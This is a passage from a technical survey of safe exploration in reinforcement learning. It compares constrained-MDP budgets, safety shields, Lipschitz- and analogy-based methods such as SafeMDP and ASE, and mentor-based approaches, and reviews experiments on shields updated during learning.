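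Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduced the dependence on the slack itself. They started from an earlier algorithm called S-OPS, which draws lots at the start of every episode between the baseline and a promising new policy. The probability of choosing the new policy is

(budget − baseline cost) / (worst-case cost − baseline cost)

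S-OPS caps the worst-case cost at the highest cost an episode can have. For route B, this again gives 0.04/0.99, and the trials can begin in the first episode, without a phase reserved for the baseline.

Zuo and Stradi distinguish the baseline's slack, d, from the largest slack that any policy has, ρ. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with at least half of the largest slack, staying within the budget throughout, and then uses this policy as its new baseline. Its regret grows with

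√K / ρ + 1 / (d · ρ)

They prove that when rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, no algorithm that stays within the budget can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

The improvement is large when the original baseline is barely safe. If route A fails in 4.9% of episodes and B in 0.1%, d is 0.001 and ρ is 0.049. Dividing √K by ρ instead of d makes that term 49 times smaller. The first trials of B still have to fit within A's small slack, but once B has a good record, its larger slack can be used to try everything else.

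If the designer knows no safe policy, the agent can't be guaranteed to stay within the budget from the start. For this case, Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm whose total excess over the budget stays below a constant, however long it runs. But episodes under the budget offset episodes over it in that total, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, an agent can alternate between the two and still have a total excess of zero.

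### When the designer already knows the safety model

The AlwaysSafe algorithm of Simão and colleagues uses a small model of everything that affects the safety cost instead of a separate baseline. The designer supplies this model, and the agent learns the rest. For a robot arm that may overheat, the model would track recent motor use but could leave out the target's location.

This small model is enough to compute a policy certain to stay within the budget. That policy can be poor because it ignores details that affect only the reward. A policy based on the full set of states can earn more reward, but the agent has to compute it from uncertain transition probabilities. In the earlier example, suppose the agent can reach the costly state with 90% probability but optimistically assumes 80% when planning. It would then take the costly action 12.5% of the time, and its expected cost would be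 0.1125, above the permitted 0.1.

Simão and colleagues compare two ways of combining these policies. The first uses the full policy if its worst-case cost is within the budget, and the simple one otherwise. In two of their test problems, the agent kept using the simple policy and never reached the best performance. The best policy spends the whole budget, so even a little uncertainty puts its worst-case cost over the limit. This is similar to the exploration deadlock, except that here the agent's data can improve without changing the decision.

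In the second way, the agent plans with a reduced budget and keeps lowering it until the resulting policy passes. This version reached the best performance in both problems without exceeding the real budget. As with route B, the agent makes progress by using part of a promising policy when it can't yet justify using all of it.

Simão and colleagues prove that AlwaysSafe stays within the budget with high probability, but they don't bound its regret. Their experiments used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. AlwaysSafe doesn't help with a route like B, because the designer would have to know B's violation rate beforehand.

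### Zero tolerance

With a threshold of zero, the permitted share of B is also zero, because a policy within the budget must have a cost of exactly zero and so can't give even a small share to a route that might fail. The regret bounds become infinite, and the deadlock returns.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in a car-racing task with a cost limit of zero, exploration always violates the constraint at first. The paper's method penalises uncertain predictions. Too small a penalty led to more violations, while one that was too large often prevented the agent from learning to earn reward at all.

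### What an average can hide

The main objection to an expected-cost budget is that it can hide individual disasters. The mixture of A and B has a worst-case risk of 5% before the draw. If the draw selects B, that episode's worst-case risk is almost 100%, and the safety of the other episodes does not help its passengers.

A defender can reply that every threshold above zero accepts some disasters. The shield would allow a route with a known failure rate of 5%, and nobody who boards before the draw is more likely to be harmed under the mixture than on that route. This reply is convincing if the draw is truly random and everyone faces it equally, but weaker if someone could stop the trip after the draw.

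The budget can also allow risks that teach the agent nothing new. Suppose the agent has learned that B fails on 40% of trips and gives a reward of 10. The best policy in the CMDP still takes B in about 10% of episodes, because this increases reward and brings the total risk to exactly 5%. Over 1,000 episodes, this policy causes about 50 violations, compared with 10 on route A alone. A designer who wants to allow extra risk only when it provides information could forbid B once the lower end of its risk interval is above the threshold.

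Costs can also offset each other within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) therefore limits the cost of each step separately, though it allows some violations during exploration. Kitamura and colleagues argue that step-by-step limits can be too strict. For example, a drone may safely use a lot of energy for a short time, as long as its battery doesn't run out.

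A designer can also set a separate limit for severe events, since Zuo and Stradi's algorithm can handle several constraints at once. If the agent may risk its own destruction in at most 0.01% of episodes, and A never causes it, the agent can choose B in at most 0.01% of episodes. The 149 trials of B would then take about 1.5 million episodes.

Even this assumes that the agent survives to the next episode. If B might destroy it for good, a fresh budget for each episode only delays the loss. An agent that tries B in 4% of episodes would first do so after about 25 episodes on average. To limit the risk over its whole life to 5%, the agent must have at most a 5% chance of ever trying B, because in the worst case the first trip is fatal. Its behaviour before that trip can't depend on whether B is dangerous. So even if B is harmless, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent never learns this.

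## How can an action be cleared before the agent has tried it?

An agent can learn that route B is safe without taking it if evidence from similar actions, a simulator or a mentor acting in its place applies to B. The deadlock arises only if the agent can learn about an action solely by trying it. That condition no longer holds here, even though the agent still obeys the shield and the shield still blocks untried actions by default. Somebody has to assume that the evidence carries over to B, and the agent usually can't test that assumption safely.

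Suppose route A's record shows that it fails in at most 2% of episodes, and the designer knows that the failure rates of the two routes differ by at most two percentage points. Then B fails in at most 4% of episodes, and a shield with a 5% threshold can allow B before the first trip. In general,

highest plausible risk of B = highest plausible risk of A + largest possible difference

More trips along A improve the first term on the right. The second has to come from the designer.

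### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) applies this idea to a robot exploring unknown terrain. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety value is at least h, and the agent can measure that value, with some noise, by visiting the state. A single visit gives more information than a trip along route B because it also shows how close the state is to being unsafe.

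SafeMDP assumes that safety changes gradually from place to place. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the value can change per unit of distance. If l(s′) is the lowest plausible value of a state s′ that the agent may already use, the algorithm clears another state s when

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two states. The lowest plausible value comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at any state from measurements nearby, with a margin of error.

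Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 30°, and its designer knows that the slope changes by at most 4° from one square to the next. Lower slopes are safer, so the rule adds the possible change instead of subtracting it. The rover starts on the first of five squares in a row and measures each slope exactly.

| Square | Measured slope | Worst case for the next square | Next square |
|---|---|---|---|
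| 1 | 21° | 25° | Cleared |
| 2 | 23° | 27° | Cleared |
| 3 | 25° | 29° | Cleared |
| 4 | 27° | 31° | Blocked |

The rover clears three squares before driving onto them, then stops. The fifth square's slope may be only 25°, but the rover can't rule out 31°. Measuring the fourth square again won't help, because the rover already knows that square's slope.

### Getting back again

A region can be safe to be in but have no safe way out, such as a flat crater floor surrounded by walls that the rover can't climb. Roderick and colleagues call such regions "safe islands". SafeMDP enters a state only if it can step there from its current safe set and can return to that set through states it has cleared.

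Moldovan and Abbeel had earlier defined safety itself this way. Under their definition, an exploration policy is safe if an agent recalled at a random time could get home with at least a chosen probability. The agent also has to know how to get home. In one of their examples, it believes that two maps are equally likely. Each map has a route back from a particular state, but the routes differ, and taking the wrong one is fatal. Entering that state is unsafe even though the agent is certain that a route back exists.

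Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies because the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. Determining whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so they enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. SafeMDP avoids this difficulty by assuming that every action has one known result, which makes finding a way back an ordinary route search.

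### Where to measure next

In SafeMDP, the agent enters only states that pass the pessimistic test above, but it chooses which of them to measure optimistically, by looking for "expanders". A state is an expander if a measurement at the upper end of its plausible range would clear at least one new state. The agent takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander, measures it, and updates the sets of safe states and expanders. It repeats this until no expander's uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold.

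Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, within a finite number of measurements, finds everything it can certify step by step from the seed set at the chosen accuracy. This can leave out much of what is safe. The fifth square in the example stays blocked forever if its slope is 25°, and so does any safe plain behind it that the rover can reach only by crossing that square. Any other method with the same knowledge would have to enter the fifth square without knowing whether it was safe.

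They tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover couldn't leave. Over 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. A version that didn't check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck. Another, which ignored the slope limit, crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A third kept both safety rules but didn't look for expanders. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

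The experiment used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they aimed for safety in each round separately because a guarantee over all rounds together leads to cautious behaviour. The proof therefore does not apply to the settings that produced the good coverage.

Later methods kept the two sets and changed what the agent does with them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified region and then looks for the best policy inside it. It can stop expanding early if the best plan already stays inside. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous motion, such as driving a car, when the designer knows the equations of motion but not where the obstacles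 are. The agent can also limit its exploration to what it needs to know to reach a goal.

### A cheaper estimate

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the cost of an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In September 2026, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced them with a much simpler estimate in an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP. It estimates the value of a state as a weighted average of the measurements taken nearby:

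estimate(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the measurement taken at state sᵢ, and the weight K is zero beyond a distance λ. The program stores the two sums for every state. A new measurement changes them only for states within λ, so the computation needed for an update doesn't grow with the amount of data.

The margin of error has two parts. One comes from random noise in the measurements, which averages out as they accumulate. The other is L · λ, the most that the neighbours' true values can differ from the state's own, and it never shrinks. With the settings from the experiments on a 20 × 20 grid, the margin is about 0.14 after 10 nearby measurements and 0.10 after 100, but it can't fall below 0.08. If there are no measurements nearby, the margin is infinite, and the state stays blocked unless the Lipschitz rule clears it from a neighbour.

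Murali and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, and that after a finite exploration phase its policy is within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best one inside the certified region. Here β is a chosen accuracy that must be larger than L · λ, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With their settings this bound is more than 16, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The bound is loose, and the agent did better in the experiments than it requires.

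On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, about a sixth of it unsafe, they compared the algorithm with SNO-MDP:

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

CoLSAFE-MDP is clearly faster than SNO-MDP. It is also reported to certify 1,979 states against SNO-MDP's 674, but a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a count of different cells. The comparison of coverage is also uneven because SNO-MDP ran with its early-stopping option, which deliberately ends the expansion early. CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements than SNO-MDP because it expands more cautiously. It is therefore a good choice when computing is the bottleneck, as it may be on a rover, but not when measurements are hard to obtain.

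### Analogies and the practice tightrope

All the methods since SafeMDP assume that the designer knows where each action leads. Roderick and colleagues drop that assumption in their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). The agent knows which state-action pairs are dangerous in themselves, because those pairs have negative rewards. It has to learn the transition probabilities, so it doesn't know which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every option is dangerous.

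Their running example is a tightrope walker who has to cross between two tall buildings and can practise on a rope a few feet off the ground. A step has the same effect on the walker's position on both ropes. The designer expresses this with an analogy function α, which matches each possible next state on the real rope with its counterpart on the practice rope, and a bound Δ on how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

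Σ |P(s, a, s′) − P(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

The pair (s, a) is a step on the real rope, and (s̃, ã) is the same step on the practice rope. Δ is 0 if the ropes behave identically, and its largest possible value is 2.

The agent can now use data from the practice step to assess the real one. Its margin of error for the real step is either the margin from its own trials of that step or the margin for the practice step plus Δ, whichever is smaller. ASE clears a step only if this margin is below half of p_min, the minimum transition probability introduced earlier. A margin that small rules out any transition the agent has never seen.

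This can take a lot of practice. With 20 states, a p_min of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.001 for each pair, the formula requires about 1.7 million trials of each practice step, even if the analogy is perfect. Roderick and colleagues say they didn't aim for a tight bound.

A precise estimate isn't enough to clear a step, because the walker also needs a way back. So ASE adds state-action pairs to the safe set in groups. The agent must be able to return to the existing safe set from every pair in the group, and every state it might reach must have an action in the group or in the existing set. The walker can't clear only the first step onto the real rope. It has to learn on the practice rope how to walk, turn round and come back from each position, and then it can clear the whole return trip.

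The condition on landing states means that ASE works with a safety threshold of zero, so it would never clear route B.

Optimism about reward determines what the agent practises. ASE repeats the following steps:

1. It plans the best route to the goal using the most favourable probabilities that fit the data, much as UCRL2 does.
2. If the whole route lies inside the safe set, the agent follows it.
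3. If not, the agent finds the pairs where the route leaves the safe set and practises safe pairs similar to them, or to the steps needed for the return.
4. If no practice could help, it marks those pairs as unsafe and plans another route.

The agent thus ignores parts of the environment that the goal doesn't require, whereas R-max would try everything.

Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE is "Safe-PAC-MDP", where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The best safe policy here means the best one that never leaves the region from which the agent can return to the seed set, which excludes safe islands.

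The proof requires a seed set in which the agent can move around freely, a known p_min, and reasonably short travel times between safe states, because the agent has to travel between where it practises and where it uses what it learned. The most demanding assumption is that whenever a safe pair lies just outside the current safe set, some return path from it consists of steps that each have a close counterpart inside the set, with a Δ of at most a quarter of p_min.

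This comes close to assuming that the deadlock can't occur. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may look stringent but argue that the result requires it, because without it the agent might become unable to expand the safe set and "end up acting sub-optimally forever". Analogies thus don't remove the deadlock in general, but shift the question from how the agent behaves to whether the designer knows in advance that there is a practice rope for every real one.

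In their experiments, an agent had to jump between islands in a grid world or between platforms in a simple game. They gave the analogies to every algorithm, including those without safety rules. The average numbers of unsafe states that the agents entered were:

| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE (optimistic, with confidence intervals) | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
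| ε-greedy (occasional random actions) | 915 | 768 |

Versions of R-max and ε-greedy restricted to ASE's safe set also avoided every unsafe state, so the safe set is what kept all three safe. ASE's advantage over these versions was that it took far fewer poor steps before settling on a good policy.

### Evidence from a mentor

If nothing in the safe set resembles route B, a mentor can supply the missing evidence by taking B. The mentor may be a person or an existing policy that the designer trusts.

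Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. A number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. When β is 95%, the agent takes its most probable models, adding them until their combined probability exceeds 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It hands control to a mentor if that value is zero or, with some randomness, if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

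They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designers never thought of that event. In the case of route B, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until somebody takes B, then predicts zero reward forever. Until somebody takes B, no data can distinguish this disaster model from the true one. If β is high enough, the disaster model stays among those the agent considers, so the worst-case value of taking B is zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If the mentor then takes B and normal rewards follow, those rewards refute the disaster model.

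So the agent relies on the exploration deadlock for its safety and on the mentor to break it. The probability that the agent respects such a precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true model at the start and c is the disaster model's initial probability relative to it. If w is 1% and c is 10%, a 95% guarantee needs a β of 99.995%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, and the agent ends up choosing the better option more than half the time. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. If the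 mentor always chooses route A, route B stays blocked. How permissive the agent becomes therefore depends on the range of things the mentor sometimes does.

These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's models. The calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent needs.

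*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each step, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent does not reason over world models, and it never observes how risky its actions were. It aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole run nearly as well as the mentor does, while asking less and less often.

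They first show that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and one of two actions is right in each section. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others. A wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks the mentor a few hundred times in a million steps has to guess in almost every section, so it makes about 500,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 4 in a million, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

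Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Their result also requires what they call local generalization, which means that advice the mentor gave in one situation must be almost as good in a similar one. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and follows the prediction only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks. The agent makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's policy, and each mistake is small because it asks in unfamiliar situations. They prove that as the run gets longer, the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero.

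The second of these can take a long time. If one number describes each situation, the bound on questions to the mentor grows as T^(5/6) over T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 questions in a million steps. With ten numbers, it is about 720,000. Plaut and colleagues reduce these figures to about 32,000 and 530,000 in their later work on irreversible environments. For complicated situations, the mentor still has to be present most of the time over any realistic period.

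Both papers measure success against the mentor, so if the mentor always takes action A, the agent may never learn that action B is better. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can outperform the mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

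### When the similarity assumption is wrong

In the rover example, the designer might believe that the slope changes by at most 2° between neighbouring squares when the true limit is 4°. The fourth square has a slope of 27°, so the worst case for the fifth is 29°, and the shield clears it. If the real slope is 31°, the rover drives onto terrain it can't handle. The rover's data could not have revealed the mistake, because the slopes of 21°, 23°, 25° and 27° differ by exactly 2° each time.

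The safety proof of Murali and colleagues shows where the reasoning fails. It clears a new state s from a safe state s′ through a chain of inequalities:

true value of s ≥ true value of s′ − L · d ≥ lowest plausible value of s′ − L · d ≥ h

Measurements support the second inequality, but the first depends entirely on L. If L is too small, the first inequality fails and the stated probability of staying safe is no longer valid.

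More data can even make the shield less safe. Suppose the rover's measurement of the fourth square has a margin of error of 2°. The worst case for the fifth is then 27° + 2° + 2° = 31°, and the shield blocks it. As more measurements shrink the margin, it no longer makes up for the designer's mistake, and the shield clears the unsafe square.

A wrong analogy has the same effect. Suppose the practice rope is indoors and the real one is outdoors, where each step carries a 1% chance that a gust throws the walker off. The true difference between the ropes is 0.02, but the designer sets Δ to 0. After enough practice without a fall, ASE clears the real rope, and a walker who needs 100 steps to cross it falls on about 63% of crossings. With the correct Δ, the margin of error would always be at least 0.02, which is too large for a p_min of 0.01, so the walker would stay off the rope.

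With a mentor, the weak point is the measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-ray images. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares spots only by size could apply advice about the smaller one to the larger. They reply that a better description of the images would distinguish the two. Their agent doesn't need that description or the value of L, only a way to tell how similar a situation is to earlier ones. The designer then has fewer numbers to get wrong, but the measure of similarity still has to reflect the danger.

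If the agent survives its first mistakes, its own data can expose a wrong assumption. In the example at the start of this section, the designer's assumption implied that B fails in at most 4% of episodes. If B really fails in 40%, the lower end of B's own interval will soon rise above 5%, as route C's did earlier, and contradict the assumption. But the shield has to check for such contradictions. If it simply uses the lower of its two upper bounds, it will keep relying on the 4% and allowing B.

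A designer can guard against these errors by overstating the possible differences, but every increase in L or Δ also blocks more safe actions, and a large enough value brings back the full deadlock. Finding a good value beforehand is hard. In the Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the settings of their Gaussian process, including the distance over which heights are related, to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. They could do that on a terrain model, where a failed climb does no damage, but a rover on unfamiliar ground would need the right settings before its first move.

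## What happened when shields were updated during learning?

Brorholt and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a cautious shield becomes permissive as the agent learns. Their agent had no mentor and no safe way to practise, so it could learn what each action does only from its own trials. The shield became less strict as the agent collected data, but in some environments it remained much stricter than a shield built from the true model.

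### The learning loop

The designer supplies the transition graph and the safety specification, but not the probabilities. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with the estimated long-term reward of every state-action pair. Training then works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, and again after every 1,000 episodes, a program estimates the transition probabilities from the counts and computes a new shield.
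2. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the shield allows. With a probability of 5%, it instead picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
3. The program adds the observed next state to the counts, and the agent updates its reward estimate.

By default, the shield has a 5% threshold, looks 100 steps ahead and uses the least-bad fallback when no action meets the threshold. Its design comes from Galesloot and colleagues, who made it for a fixed dataset collected by another policy, so their shield couldn't influence its own data. In the loop, each shield affects most of the data used to build the next one.

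Brorholt and colleagues found that updating the shield during learning may not produce the best possible shield, even after many episodes, because an early shield can keep the agent out of large parts of the environment that are safe.

### Five environments, 21 configurations

They tested the loop in five simulated environments:

| Environment | States | Task | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a passing plane | The other plane changes altitude at random, and the agent's own aircraft sometimes fails to respond |
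| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal | The agent may slip towards the predator, more often when it is close |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals with different rewards | The agent may slip in a random direction and fall into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps | The road with the higher reward is risky |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well, or leave early | The well may pull the agent in, and later checkpoints are riskier |

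The shields differed in how they turned counts into probabilities. Four used intervals, either Hoeffding's or linearly updating ones, and judged actions by either the worst or the best case. A fifth used a single estimate with a prior. The default was the robust shield with linearly updating intervals.

One baseline agent had no shield, only a penalty for violations, and the other had the true-model shield. In total, Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. They measured the reward of every final policy over 1,000 episodes. To find the probability that the policy would violate safety in an episode, they used a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly.

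### How close the learned shield came to the true-model shield

In crossroads, the unshielded agent earned 9.57 and violated safety in 40.1% of episodes. With the default shield, it earned 5.12 and never violated safety. The shield correctly blocked the more rewarding road, so this result provides little evidence about the deadlock.

Gravity is more informative, because there the true-model shield shows how much reward was available at an acceptable risk:

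| Gravity | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True-model shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust shield, linearly updating intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Robust shield, Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0% |

Without a shield, the agent almost always crashed, despite the penalty. The default shield prevented most of these crashes, but the agent using it earned 58% less reward than the agent with the true-model shield and was only 0.6 percentage points safer. With Hoeffding intervals, the shield prevented every violation, but the agent's reward was negative. Each step in gravity slightly reduces the reward, so that agent probably reached few or no checkpoints.

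The results during training were similar. In most environments, the default shield led to about as many violations as the true-model shield, but the agent with the true-model shield could explore more freely.

Brorholt and colleagues also measured how far the shield's probabilities were from the real probabilities, averaged over all state-action pairs. The first update brought the largest improvement. Later data mostly improved the estimates for transitions that the agent already used often, which hardly changed the average. The researchers don't consider this a defect, since learning every probability precisely would mean visiting dangerous places many times. That is a good reason not to explore near the gravity well, but the average error would level off in the same way if the agent were neglecting a safe and better route.

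### Locking onto the first route

The most surprising result came from the aircraft environment, where the more cautious assumption led to a less safe agent. The final policies under both robust shields violated safety in more than 8% of episodes, compared with 5.2% under one of the less pessimistic estimators.

The fallback explains this. As with routes A and B earlier, the initial tie for least bad breaks in favour of the route the agent has used most, and the shield then keeps the agent on that route even if an unexplored alternative is safer.

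For example, suppose one action has failed in 40 of 500 trials, and another has succeeded in all 5 of its trials. With the default settings, the upper end of the interval is about 10% for the first action and at least 50% for the second. Neither meets the 5% threshold, so the fallback chooses the first action, which fails 8% of the time. An optimistic shield would block the first action, because the lower end of its interval is about 7.8%, and allow the second, so the agent could find out how good it is.

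In the aircraft environment, the shield used the fallback for most decisions, and its estimates improved more slowly than in any other environment. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the other plane, whose random movements take a lot of data to learn. Episodes also end after 20 steps, so 10,000 episodes would give an average of only 120 actions for each of the 1,665 states. A robust shield with Hoeffding intervals needs more than 1,500 trials without a violation to classify an action like route B as safe.

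In antlion, Brorholt and colleagues mapped how often the agent visited each state during a run of 10,000 episodes. Agents with robust shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while those with the true-model shield or no shield spread out more around their routes. The agent whose shield used a single estimate with a prior almost never left the area where it started. So an agent can get stuck even if its shield doesn't assume the worst case. The prior alone can make an unfamiliar action look too risky, as it did for route B.

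*Guardian* (2025) found a similar narrowing with other safety methods. Agents restricted by an action mask or by a shield made from a classifier visited fewer different states, and spread their visits less evenly, than agents using the paper's own method, whose results were close to those of an agent with no safety restrictions. Because the paper proposes a competing method, the comparison could be biased towards making the others look restrictive, but the result agrees with the antlion maps.

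### Updating more often can make things worse

It seems natural to update the shield as often as possible, so that it always uses the latest data. But in four of the five environments, the default shield gave better results on at least one measure when it changed less often. Each cell shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
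|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0% |
| 500 | 14.99, 10.5% | −10.46, 11.0% | 84.78, 4.1% | 2.95, 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 14.81, 7.8% | 6.17, 3.7% | 54.40, 3.6% | 11.02, 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In aircraft, the rate of unsafe episodes fell from 12.9% to 7.0% as the interval between updates grew, with almost no loss of reward. In antlion, both reward and safety were much better with an interval of 1,000 episodes than with 500. In gravity, reward rose steadily with longer intervals, but risk also rose at the longest one. In sinkholes, the agent became somewhat safer with longer intervals, but its reward was highest at 500 episodes. In crossroads, the interval made no difference. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single choice is best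 everywhere.

Lock-in would explain the results in aircraft and antlion, because a longer interval prolongs the initial tie and gives the agent more time to try alternatives.

In the earlier two-route example, an agent that can choose freely for 1,000 episodes may well take route B 200 times. With the default intervals, 190 trips without a violation are enough for the shield to allow B, so the first update would leave it open. If the first update came after 100 episodes, B could have at most 100 trips, and the shield might block it in favour of whichever route had been taken more often.

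The additional freedom leads to violations during learning, which the table omits because it covers only the final policies. If B fails on 40% of trips, those 200 trips cause about 80 violations before the shield reacts.

Updates also disrupt the agent's learning. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped after the first update because the agent had learned its policy under a different set of allowed actions. The reward recovered as the agent adapted.

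### How far ahead the shield looks

In gravity, the lookahead had an even larger effect than the update interval:

| Steps of lookahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A longer lookahead reveals more distant dangers. Small uncertainties also add up over more steps, so a robust shield becomes stricter even if the real danger is no greater.

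Shortening the lookahead doesn't make up for missing knowledge. With a 50-step lookahead, the agent earned almost as much as with the true-model shield (19.36 against 19.86), but it was unsafe in 13.2% of episodes instead of 4.5%. The true-model shield can allow good routes while blocking bad ones, but shortening the lookahead unblocks some of both.

In crossroads, the agent took the risky road with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer and the safe road with 100 or more. At the shorter lookaheads, it violated safety in 40.1% of episodes, just as it did without a shield. One would expect the switch to happen at a shorter lookahead, since a 40% risk spread evenly over 100 steps would exceed the 5% threshold after about 10 steps. In the other three environments, the lookahead had a much smaller effect on safety.

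### Exploring past the shield

Brorholt and colleagues addressed the deadlock with the random choice in the second step of the loop. To test whether this helped, they compared it with a version where the agent chose randomly only among actions the shield allowed.

In the restricted version, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found at least one acceptable route. This kept it from finding better routes in antlion and gravity. In some of the other environments, the restriction hardly affected the reward because the first route was good enough. The deadlock therefore matters mainly when the first acceptable route is a poor one.

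Letting the agent choose from all actions breaks the deadlock by dropping the first of its three premises, compliance with the shield. The shield therefore gives no protection on those steps.

For a single decision, the added danger is small. With two routes to choose from, an agent that picks at random 5% of the time takes route B in 2.5% of episodes. If B always failed and A failed 1% of the time, the total risk would be about 3.5%, still below the 5% threshold. Under the tighter interval, the shield would unblock B after 149 trials without a failure. Those trials would take this agent about 5,960 episodes, compared with about 3,690 for the agent that tries B as often as the threshold allows.

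The risk is much greater if the agent makes a random choice at every step. Suppose each state offers four actions, one of which is always fatal. The agent then takes a fatal action on 1.25% of steps, which gives it a 22% chance of doing so at least once in a 20-step episode and a 72% chance in a 100-step episode. A perfect shield on the remaining 95% of steps can't prevent this. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations may be unavoidable in their setting and aim to keep the number low.

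A designer could limit the damage by deciding at random, once per episode, whether that episode may contain random steps. If only 5% of episodes may contain them, exploration adds at most five percentage points to the risk, however long the episodes are. This restriction would also slow learning considerably.

Random exploration is slow even without this limit. With four actions per state, the agent randomly picks a particular blocked action on 1.25% of its visits to that state, so 149 trials take about 11,900 visits. An agent that visits the state once per episode wouldn't complete those trials in 10,000 episodes. This may partly explain why the agent with the default shield still earned so much less in gravity than the agent with the true-model shield, even though it could explore past its shield.

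Many of the method's risky trials are also unnecessary. Suppose route C, which fails 40% of the time, is available too. The agent now picks each of the three routes at random in about 1.7% of episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, that means about 167 random trips along C and 67 violations, although a dozen trips would usually show that C is too dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring states and actions with few trials over choosing uniformly. As with the safety budget, the agent could also stop exploring an action once the lower end of that action's risk interval exceeds the threshold.

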